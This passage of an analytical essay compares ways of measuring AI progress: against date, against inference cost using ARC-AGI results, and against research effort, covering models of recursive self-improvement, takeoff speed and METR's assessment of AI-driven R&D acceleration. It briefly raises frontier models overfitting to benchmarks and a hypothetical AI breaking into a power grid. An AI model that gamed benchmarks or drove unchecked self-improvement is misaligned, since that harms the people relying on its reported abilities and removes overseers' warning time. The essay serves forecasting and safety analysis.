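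Christiano replies that a system that is great at improving AI will come after one that is mediocre at it, so AI will speed up its own development slightly, then significantly, then radically. If he is right, the growth rate will start rising before the most dangerous period. People who follow the trend by date will be able to see this happen if they watch for changes in the growth rate instead of extending the old line.

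However, the change would take time to see. If progress on Epoch's index doubled from 10 to 20 points a year, the index would take about seven months to get 6.1 points ahead of the old trend, which is the size of the largest single step between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Until then, an observer might mistake the acceleration for one unusually good release. If AI went from mediocre to excellent at research in less than seven months, the trend would give little warning even if Christiano is right about the order.

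The objection therefore applies much more strongly to using dates to predict progress than to using them to measure warning time. A forecaster can project the inputs first and then work out when a capability should arrive. The forecast of time horizons under slower compute growth does this, starting from OpenAI's spending projections.

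## The case for money spent

OpenAI announced its first two reasoning models, o1 and o3, about three months apart in late 2024. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle test, o1 scored up to 32% and o3 up to 88%. The leap looks enormous on a plot against date, which leaves out cost. The best o3 run used over 1,000 times as much computing per puzzle as the low-compute version of o1.

Longer reasoning and repeated attempts both cost money, so measuring spending puts these two uses of inference compute on one axis. It also lets readers compare a model's cost with that of paying a person to do the same task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, plots scores against cost per task because it considers efficiency part of intelligence (*ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*).

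### Ord's argument about log cost

In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, January 2025), Ord argued that people were misreading OpenAI's charts, which showed scores rising in a straight line against a logarithmic cost axis. Suppose a model scores 20% at $1 a task and gains 20 points with each tenfold increase in cost. It needs $10 a task to score 40%, $100 to score 60% and $1,000 to score 80%. The line on the chart is straight, but going from 20% to 40% costs an extra $9 a task, while going from 60% to 80% costs an extra $900.

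With brute force, each equal gain typically multiplies the cost. Ord points to *Large Language Monkeys*, which ran a model up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Its results also looked fairly straight on a log axis between about 20% and 80%, so a straight line can't show whether a reasoning model is doing anything cleverer than making repeated attempts.

Developers scale training compute by multiples, which is a good reason to plot it on a log axis. But they pay for a training run once and can spread the cost over every question the model answers, while they pay for inference compute each time someone asks a question.

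Ord proposes comparing whole curves over a range of costs that both systems cover. A better system might reach the same score for less money, gain more from each tenfold increase in cost, or level off at a higher score. OpenAI's results didn't allow this comparison, because nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost.

He then converted the cost gap into time. The high-compute version of o3 cost about $3,000 a puzzle, and an untrained person would solve one for about $3. Epoch AI's estimates at the time suggested that better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of 3 each year and that computing got 1.4 times cheaper, so costs would fall about fourfold a year. The time needed to close a cost gap is

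years = log(cost gap) / log(annual fall in cost).

A 1,000-fold gap takes about five years to close at fourfold a year. Ord concluded that OpenAI had previewed what the same money should buy in 2030, and that people who treated the result as three months of progress would overestimate future progress.

The answer depends heavily on how fast costs fall. The last column of the table uses a gap of 10,000, which would apply if each puzzle had cost $30,000.

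| Annual fall in cost | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap | Years to close a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 10x | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 50x | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 400x | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The formula predicts when a result will become affordable, but not whether the older model could have achieved it with a bigger budget. If o1 would have levelled off at 50%, no amount of money would have got it to 88%, and o3 was a real advance however much it cost. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) took this view, calling o3 a "step-function increase" and stating that more computing could not have got such results from GPT-4. Ord thought o3 was probably better than o1 at a given cost, but considered the public data weak evidence.

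### What happened to the price

ARC Prize tested a preview version of o3 on 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which it keeps unpublished and shows to outside models only through the developers' interfaces. With 6 samples per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7%. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, it used 172 times as much computing and scored 87.5%.

The preview never went on sale, so its price is a guess, and ARC Prize has changed that guess twice for the same run. It first put the larger run at about $3,400 a puzzle. In March 2025 it switched to the prices of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, which implied up to $30,000 according to Sherwood News. In December 2025 it switched to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charges for o3-pro, which gives the current figure of $4,560. If costs fall fourfold a year, the first revision alone would have added 1.6 years to Ord's forecast. The current figure is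 about 1,500 times the $3 Ord used for a person, or 900 times the $5 that ARC Prize says it paid, so his method still gives roughly five years.

Later systems matched or beat the o3 preview's scores on ARC-AGI-1 for much less money. The table compares them with the preview, using ARC Prize's current prices for the preview.

| o3 preview's score and cost per task | Later system | Its score and cost per task | Fall in cost | Months | Annual rate |
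|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.7%, $27 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 75%, $0.49 | 54x | 11 | 80x |
| 87.5%, $4,560 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 90.5%, $11.64 | 390x | 12 | 390x |
| 87.5%, $4,560 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 98%, $0.52 | 8,800x | 14 | 2,400x |
| 87.5%, $4,560 | Claude Opus 4.8 (low effort), June 2026 | 88.0%, $0.67 | 6,800x | 17 | 450x |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). That post compares Gemini 3 Pro with the o3 preview at an older price of $200, which would make the fall in price about 400-fold instead of 54-fold. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from an ARC Prize post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, and the Opus 4.8 figures come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Gemini 3.1 Pro result comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

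Ord's best guess was that AI systems would beat 88% at a human's price in less than six years. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 13 months after he published, so he was correct, but he had expected it to take years. His advice to compare systems at equal cost is still good. The fourfold rate was far too slow for this test, though he had warned that a rate estimated from training might not apply to inference.

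### How far to trust the fall

ARC Prize's official scores all come from the semi-private set, so the runs are comparable in that important respect. Scores on the public puzzles tend to be higher. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, found that eight systems tested on both sets scored 5 to 38 points lower on the semi-private puzzles. With only 100 puzzles, a score near 88% has a standard error of about three points, so the table's scores of 87.5%, 88.0% and 90.5% are effectively the same, while the 98% is clearly higher.

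The rates above 300-fold a year probably exaggerate how quickly AI gets cheaper, because they start from a very inefficient run. The o3 preview's expensive run cost 170 times as much as its cheaper one and scored 12 points higher. It was on the flat part of its curve, where each additional point is very expensive. A later model that levels off at a higher score can reach 88% while its own curve is still steep, so the price of that score falls sharply. The rate of 80-fold a year at 75% is a better guide because it starts from the cheaper run. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gap would close in about 1.6 years.

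High scores were possible for less than even the cheaper run cost. ARC Prize reported at the time that a large ensemble of low-compute programs from its competition could score 81% on a separate private set. Those programs were built for these puzzles and could do little else, whereas o3 was a general model, though OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored only 41% at its low setting, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

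Later models may have had even more practice. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that frontier models have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and its successor ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's numbering of colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Some of the fall in price therefore probably comes from training on this kind of puzzle, and wouldn't carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

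Whether the price is per token or per task also matters. The larger o3 run used about 57 million tokens on each puzzle. At o3-pro's price, the $0.67 per puzzle spent on Opus 4.8 would buy only about 8,400 tokens. Even if Opus 4.8's tokens were ten times cheaper, $0.67 would buy 84,000, and o3 used almost 700 times as many. Most of the saving must therefore have come from using fewer tokens, which an index of token prices would not measure.

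An index of token prices can also err in the other direction. If a new model charges half as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens to reason, each task costs five times as much. The useful measure of progress is the lowest price of completing a task at a given success rate. The price per task can differ greatly between models sold at the same time, even when their success rates are similar. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 for about five cents a task, and The Decoder notes that o1-pro needed about $11 for a similar result.

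### Separating better models from bigger budgets

When a new model costs more and scores higher, an analyst can try to split the gain into two parts. Ord did this for Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which has no reasoning mode.

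He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a trend line. At the older model's token count, the vertical gap between that model's score and the line is the gain from better training at equal inference compute. The line's rise from there is the gain from using more tokens.

| Test | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
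|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition maths) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens as the older one. Epoch AI researchers had credited training with about half the gains from reasoning models, but they compared the older model with a version of the new one that still wrote answers twice as long, a difference that Ord's method removes.

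The split between reinforcement learning and inference is partly an accounting choice, though. The older model couldn't have gained 28 points by writing 30 times as much, because reinforcement learning taught its successor to use long chains of reasoning. Ord accepts this, but still assigns those points to inference because someone has to pay for the extra tokens every time the model runs. That division is right for someone worried about running costs. But it doesn't show that the gains will stay expensive, and on ARC-AGI-1 they became cheap within about a year.

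### ARC-AGI-3, where the bill barely grew

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a set of small puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores (h/a)², capped slightly above the human score. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%, and unfinished levels score zero.

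The best score rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September. The table shows the cost of ARC Prize's runs on the 55 semi-private games. It includes only runs on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and gives every developer's model the same minimal support.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Cost of the run | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | About $6,700 | $120 |
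| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | About $10,000 | $180 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Close to $20,000 | $360 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Not given | Not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | $26,098 | $475 |

The March cost is an average based on ARC Prize's June estimate that retesting its six earlier models would cost $40,000 in total. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra come from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives no cost, and it gives a score for only one effort level because the testing window was short.

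From March to September, the cost rose about fourfold while the score rose 125-fold. At Ord's rate, the cost of the September result would take about a year to fall to the March level. At constant cost, the rise would then have taken about a year and a half instead of less than six months. At the 80-fold rate seen on ARC-AGI-1, it would have taken about nine months. Either would be very fast for a climb from almost nothing to 62.7%, so higher spending accounts for little of it.

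Astra's results also support this point. On the standard harness, its best run was also its cheapest. It scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. A model that understands a game probably finishes in fewer turns, and every turn costs money, so cost per task is partly a result of ability as well as an input that the developer chooses. A plot of Astra's scores against cost slopes downwards, which we wouldn't expect if higher spending were what raised the scores.

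Changes to the test are a more serious complication. ARC Prize rewrote its prompt in June to tell models that their replies would carry over to the next turn, and it didn't retest the earlier models. The old wording had mainly lowered the scores of GPT and Gemini models, so it probably had little effect on the best March score, which came from a Claude model.

The harness can make a bigger difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had been losing its private reasoning after every action, and its oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise its history, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. Astra, which also gained from similar features, scored 99.9% for $18,817. That is 92 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%,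 at slightly lower cost, but part of the rise came from the harness.

According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings of this kind if they are available to every customer and the tester clearly reports the settings and the cost. A plot against money needs both the settings and the cost, because otherwise a change of settings can look like a new ability.

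### When rising costs matter less

Ord's critics point out that the supply of computing grows exponentially too. In the invented example, each 20 points costs ten times as much as the last. If the price of computing falls fourfold a year, a customer with a fixed budget can buy ten times as much, and so gain 20 points, every 1.7 years. Chess programs improved steadily for decades in this way, although each equal gain required multiplying the computing power.

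Ord largely agrees about the past. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he writes that AI progress can be impressive as a function of time even if it isn't as a function of resources. He questions how long the growth can last. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he says that developers' capacity to serve models and customers' ability to pay will limit gains from inference compute, and he expects developers to return partly to pre-training.

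Another objection is that longer tasks should cost more. A person charges more for ten hours of work than for one, and that doesn't make the longer job inefficient. On average, an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes people about 30 seconds and an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle about 300. At its low setting, Opus 4.8 cost $0.67 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 and $1.68 on ARC-AGI-2. Its cost rose 2.5-fold while human time rose tenfold, although its score also fell from 88% to 62%.

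This suggests dividing the cost by what a person would charge for the same task. The larger o3 run cost about 900 times as much as a person, and Opus 4.8 later matched its score for about a seventh of a person's price. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Astra's best standard run therefore cost at least 26 times as much as a person. This gap is much smaller than o3's, and at Ord's fourfold annual rate it would close in about 2.4 years.

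The ratio is most useful for deciding whether AI will replace paid work, and less useful when a single success is worth far more than a person's wages. Ord notes that a wealthy project might reach something extremely valuable, such as self-improving AI, before it runs out of money. The same applies to dangerous abilities. The larger o3 run cost about $456,000 for all 100 puzzles, which is a lot for a puzzle test but very little for a government or a large company. If an AI system could find a way into a power grid for that price, the date of the first success would matter more than the date when it became cheap.

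A safety tester who spends heavily on each task can also get an early look at what ordinary users will soon be able to afford. The o3 preview, for example, showed in December 2024 what models would do for less than a dollar 14 months later. Spending 1,000 times the normal amount would give five years' notice at Ord's fourfold rate, but only about 19 months at the 80-fold rate.

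## The case for research effort

ARC-AGI-1 puzzles became cheap to solve largely because researchers found better ways to build and train models. If AI systems take over much of this research, the research effort going into AI each year will depend on how capable AI already is. A plot of progress against the date would then bend upwards even if each unit of effort achieved no more than before, while a plot against cumulative effort would keep its shape.

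In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson estimates that the top human researchers behind today's biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits". A company with AI systems as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies.

An example from Davidson, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, shows how much the axis matters. Suppose 20,000 researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI can match human researchers, the easier ideas have been used up and a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. The same 20,000 people would need 200 years. But a developer could run 100 million AI researchers on a tenth of its training hardware, and they would finish in about two weeks. (Davidson rounds this up to a month.) The doubling looks like an explosion on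 a date axis, even though it spans more of an effort axis than any earlier doubling.

### Deriving the curve

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a standard economic model of innovation to AI. Let A be the level of AI software. If researchers halve the training compute needed to reach some fixed performance, A doubles. By one simple measure, the time needed to train a model to the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Let E be research effort per year. A simplified version of the model is

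dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E.

The constant β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a unit of effort always improves the software by the same percentage. If β is 1, the percentage gain from a unit of effort halves each time A doubles.

Now let Q be cumulative effort, so that dQ/dt = E. Dividing the first equation by the second removes both time and yearly effort:

dA/dQ = A^(1−β).

For β above zero, integrating this, and counting Q from a point where A was negligible, gives

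A = (βQ)^(1/β).

Software therefore grows as cumulative effort to the power 1/β. This is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and each doubling of A multiplies the cumulative effort required by 2^β. The relationship doesn't depend on when the effort was made or on whether people or machines supplied it.

The curve against the date depends on how effort grows. If effort is constant, A rises as a power of time. If effort grows exponentially, so does A. If AI does the research, and better software lets the same hardware do proportionally more of it, then E = kA for some constant k, and

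dA/dt = k · A^(2−β).

When β is below 1, the exponent is above 1 and A reaches infinity in finite time. When β is 0, A follows the simple hyperbola from the models of world output. The table assumes that effort is proportional to A and that the first doubling takes a year.

| β | Cumulative effort needed to double A | Length of the fifth doubling | Long-run path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 3 months | Infinite after 3.4 years |
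| 1 | 2x | 1 year | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 2.8x | 4 years | Growth keeps slowing |

The first row describes only a period of acceleration, because real software will reach some limit before it becomes infinite. All three rows are straight lines on the effort plot.

The derivation assumes that β stays constant and that only the total effort matters, not how quickly developers spend it. The second assumption is doubtful, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to wait for one another's results. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists often allow for this by raising labour in the model to a constant power, λ. If λ were 0.5, a hundred researchers would achieve in one year what ten could achieve in about three, using 100 researcher-years instead of 32. Cumulative effort would then no longer give a single curve, because the same effort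 would achieve less when rushed. Reaching infinity in finite time would also require β to be below λ, not just below 1.

### What compute bottlenecks change

AI researchers still need computers for their experiments. Astral Codex Ten describes the sceptics' view that the first few thousand AI researchers would finish all the work they could do without another long training run, and then have to wait for that run.

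Davidson uses a parameter from economics, ρ, for how easily one input can replace another, and sets it at −0.5. In a simple version that gives labour L and experimental compute K equal weight, effort is

E = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Suppose L and K both start at 1 and only labour grows. At Davidson's value of ρ, ten times the labour raises effort 2.3-fold, a hundred times raises it 3.3-fold, and no amount can raise it more than fourfold. Once effort nears that ceiling, it stops rising with A, and progress over time slows to the pace it would have under constant effort. An analyst who plotted A against labour alone would see the curve flatten and might conclude that ideas had run out.

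Training compute can be a bottleneck too, if new algorithms only work well in large models. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider capability equal to min(A, T) · T, where T is training compute. If T stopped growing at 100, capability could never exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms became.

AI may also speed up only some of the work. If a training run has two stages that use equal compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, total compute only halves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a real case in which human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code.

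Bottlenecks like these can limit what looks like the start of an explosion to a temporary burst of growth. They can also ease as more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more compute, although Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic feedback loops to be slower.

### Davidson's model in effective compute

Davidson's 2023 model uses effective compute as its input axis instead of effort. As effective compute grows, AI can automate more tasks. That AI attracts investment and speeds up the development of chips and algorithms, which increases effective compute further. The model simulates how long this growth takes to move AI from automating 20% of economic tasks to automating 100%, with each task weighted by its share of output.

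According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's distribution for the gap runs from 1 to 9 orders of magnitude and peaks around 4. The comparison with chimpanzee brains suggests a small gap. So does the difficulty of automating just a fifth of a job, because a system that can do that much may need little more to do the rest. The huge variety of tasks in the economy suggests a large gap.

His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, divide the speed of crossing, measured in orders of magnitude per year, into three sources.

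| Source of growth | Decade before the model | While crossing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

AI doubles the rate of progress in both chips and algorithms in this table, but slower growth in spending offsets part of the gain. Crossing a gap of about 3.5 orders of magnitude then takes roughly 3 years. It takes half a year in his aggressive case, where the gap is 1 order of magnitude and the speed is 2 per year, and 16 years in his conservative case, where the gap is 8 and the speed is 0.5.

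The average of 1.3 doesn't show how much progress accelerates. In the median simulation, software doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, and every 0.2 years when it is one year away. Davidson thinks the step from full automation to superintelligence would more likely than not take less than a year.

A simpler example shows what acceleration does to the conversion from compute to years. At a steady one order of magnitude a year, a gap of four takes four years. If the rate doubles after each order of magnitude, the same gap takes

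1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875 years,

or about 1.9. The last order of magnitude takes six and a half weeks. If the doubling continued, a gap of eight would take only 1.99 years, barely longer than a gap of four. Under steady growth, the width of the gap largely determines how much time people have. Under this kind of acceleration, the speed at the start matters far more.

Effective compute has some of the same appeal as cumulative effort. If capability depends only on effective compute, AI-led research moves systems along the curve faster without changing it. But the amount of effective compute is hard to establish. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The lowest is for pre-training small models, and the highest is for the whole process of building a model. The estimate for pre-training frontier models is 2.5-fold. With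 training compute growing fivefold a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute takes 3.6 years to cross at the 2.5-fold rate and 2.4 years at the tenfold rate.

Plotting capability against research effort shows breakthroughs that an effective-compute axis hides, as long as researchers can measure effort independently of its results. If a small team made software ten times as efficient in a month, the effort plot would show a nearly vertical step.

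### The argument from human evolution

Davidson assumes that capability improves continuously with effective compute. Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect more abrupt improvement, and their best-known evidence is human evolution. Animals have had brains for around 500 million years, but the human and chimpanzee lines split only about 6 million years ago. If evolution went from apes to humans capable of engineering in about 1% of that time, with a modest increase in brain size, then AI might also go from moderately useful to overwhelmingly powerful after a small amount of further development.

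Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for engineering ability. As Astral Codex Ten summarises the argument, brains had built up unused potential for engineering, which was released all at once. The preceding 500 million years are therefore a poor measure of effort, since they included hardly any selection for engineering ability. The human lead might look much less sudden if plotted against selection for the relevant abilities. AI developers try to improve useful abilities directly, so they should leave less potential unused.

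Davidson has suggested a version of the argument that avoids this reply. Suppose evolution had always selected for speed. It would produce cheetahs and falcons, and then happen to produce humans, who run slowly but invent cars and rockets. Speed would jump even though evolution had selected for it from the start, so changing the axis from time to effort wouldn't smooth the curve.

He thinks he would be two or three times as likely to see this evidence if a new AI technique could bring a gain of several orders of magnitude within months as he would if none could. Someone who had put the chance of such a technique at 10% should then raise it to between 18% and 25%. He doesn't give the evidence more weight because nobody has observed this imagined evolution, it would be only one case, and evolution differs from AI research in important ways.

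Astral Codex Ten questions whether this possibility belongs on a compute axis at all, since someone might invent a new kind of AI at any level of compute. That seems right. Davidson's model describes progress within the current approach and gives little information about how likely a different approach is to replace it.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Effort need not rise in exact proportion to the software level. If it rises as A^φ, the derivation implies that progress accelerates without any extra human labour or compute when φ is greater than β. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. In industries from farming to semiconductors, and in earlier studies of software, ideas got harder to find too quickly for this acceleration to happen without further feedback.

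They estimate whether AI meets the condition by multiplying three quantities:

return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from software > 1.

The return to research is 1/β in the simplified model. Dividing the past growth rate of software by that of research effort gives a return of about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so one more point needs roughly 15% better software. With a return of 1, each point has to increase research effort by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

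How much each point really adds is the least certain part. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, which is already below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

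However, the conclusion is sensitive to the other inputs, which the table holds fixed. The table varies only the growth rates used to calculate the return to research. The tenfold and 2.5-fold rates are published estimates of algorithmic progress, but the fivefold rate for effort is hypothetical.

| Annual growth of software | Annual growth of effort | Return to research | Extra effort needed per index point |
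|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 1.0 | 15% |
| 2.5x | 3x | 0.8 | 18% |
| 10x | 3x | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3x | 5x | 0.7 | 23% |

If the tenfold estimate is correct, 9% per point would already be enough. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note about it for METR (2026), and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably while outside inputs keep growing. Suppose human labour and compute together grow at a rate x, and AI multiplies their effect by A^φ. The growth rate of software then settles at

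x / (β − φ).

With β = 1 and no feedback, software grows at rate x. At 9% a point, φ is about 0.56, and software eventually grows 2.3 times as fast. If labour and compute stopped growing, software growth would gradually slow.

Several measurements suggest that the feedback grew stronger during 2026. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that the share of Anthropic's research work led by Claude under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to an index of the company's research. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared choices about what to do next in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. These figures show that AI is doing more of the work, but they don't measure how much faster the work goes.

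For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. METR believes Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, although it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

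How much of the acceleration comes from AI is a matter of judgment. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that researchers estimate AI could account for about 80% of it. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. The timing calls for some caution, because the faster trend starts in October 2025, months before Claude led even 1% of the research. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part at that stage.

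The size of the acceleration also depends on which models the analyst includes. Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when every developer's models are included, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods. Mowshowitz reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and that including the newest internal models raised a later estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

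Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to know exactly how much.

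A doubled pace wouldn't prove that the acceleration can sustain itself. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software improves threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. At double that pace, effective compute would grow 225-fold a year, so software would have to improve 45-fold if training compute still grew fivefold. In the formula above, a φ of about 0.71 would eventually produce that improvement, which is still below the threshold of 1. But φ may be rising. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

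It matters whether AI slightly less or slightly more than doubles the pace of progress, because Anthropic's policy sets its danger threshold at two years of progress in one. In its August report, the company said AI had sped up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its November filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it already has.

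### Why effort is so hard to measure

An effort axis needs a single quantity that combines researchers, experiments and AI assistance. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. If salaries are a third of spending and staff numbers grow 2.5-fold a year, and compute is the other two-thirds and grows 3.3-fold, effort grows threefold a year. Those figures are in line with published estimates, but company headcounts include many people who aren't researchers. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much they spend on running AI for research.

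An OpenAI chart that Willison describes shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. That is about half the cost of eight hours of human work at $150 an hour. A count of human researcher-years would leave out all of the agents' work, so software would seem to improve sharply with hardly any extra effort.

Adding the agents' work requires a conversion between human and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest multiplying the compute used to run the agents by the agents' capability raised to some power. The horizontal axis then depends partly on capability, so effort loses some of its advantage over effective compute. If a breakthrough made the agents much more capable, the analyst would record more effort as well as better software. Measuring effort in dollars avoids this problem, but a dollar buys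 more computing each year, and no existing price index suits a mixture of wages and chips.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are very uncertain. Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Yet measured progress was only about twice as fast as before. Bottlenecks could explain some of the difference. In the equal-weight formula with ρ at −0.5, 12 times the labour raises effort only 2.4-fold. The staff may also be overestimating their productivity gains.

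Some evidence suggests that people overestimate how much AI helps them at work. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people had misjudged AI's effect on their productivity. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk reporting, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

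Small public projects offer a cleaner measurement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the main contributors and also had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. According to The Decoder, both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. At that average, the 33-fold improvement took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work by one person.

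METR considers the figure very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that didn't work, so a record of only the successful changes would miss most of the effort. The average also can't show whether later gains took more work than early ones, which is what β measures. The same question applies to AI agents. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because agents' contributions so far seem to be mostly low-hanging fruit. If the remaining improvements are much harder for agents to find, their early rate of improvement will overstate what the same effort can achieve later.

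## AlphaGo measured by date, hardware and effort

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0. No program had ever beaten a professional at the full game without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1. The president of the British Go Association called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength", a remark Miles Brundage quotes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay from the day before the match with Lee. DeepMind published unusually detailed results, so we can check how sudden AlphaGo's improvement looks against date, hardware and (much more roughly) effort.

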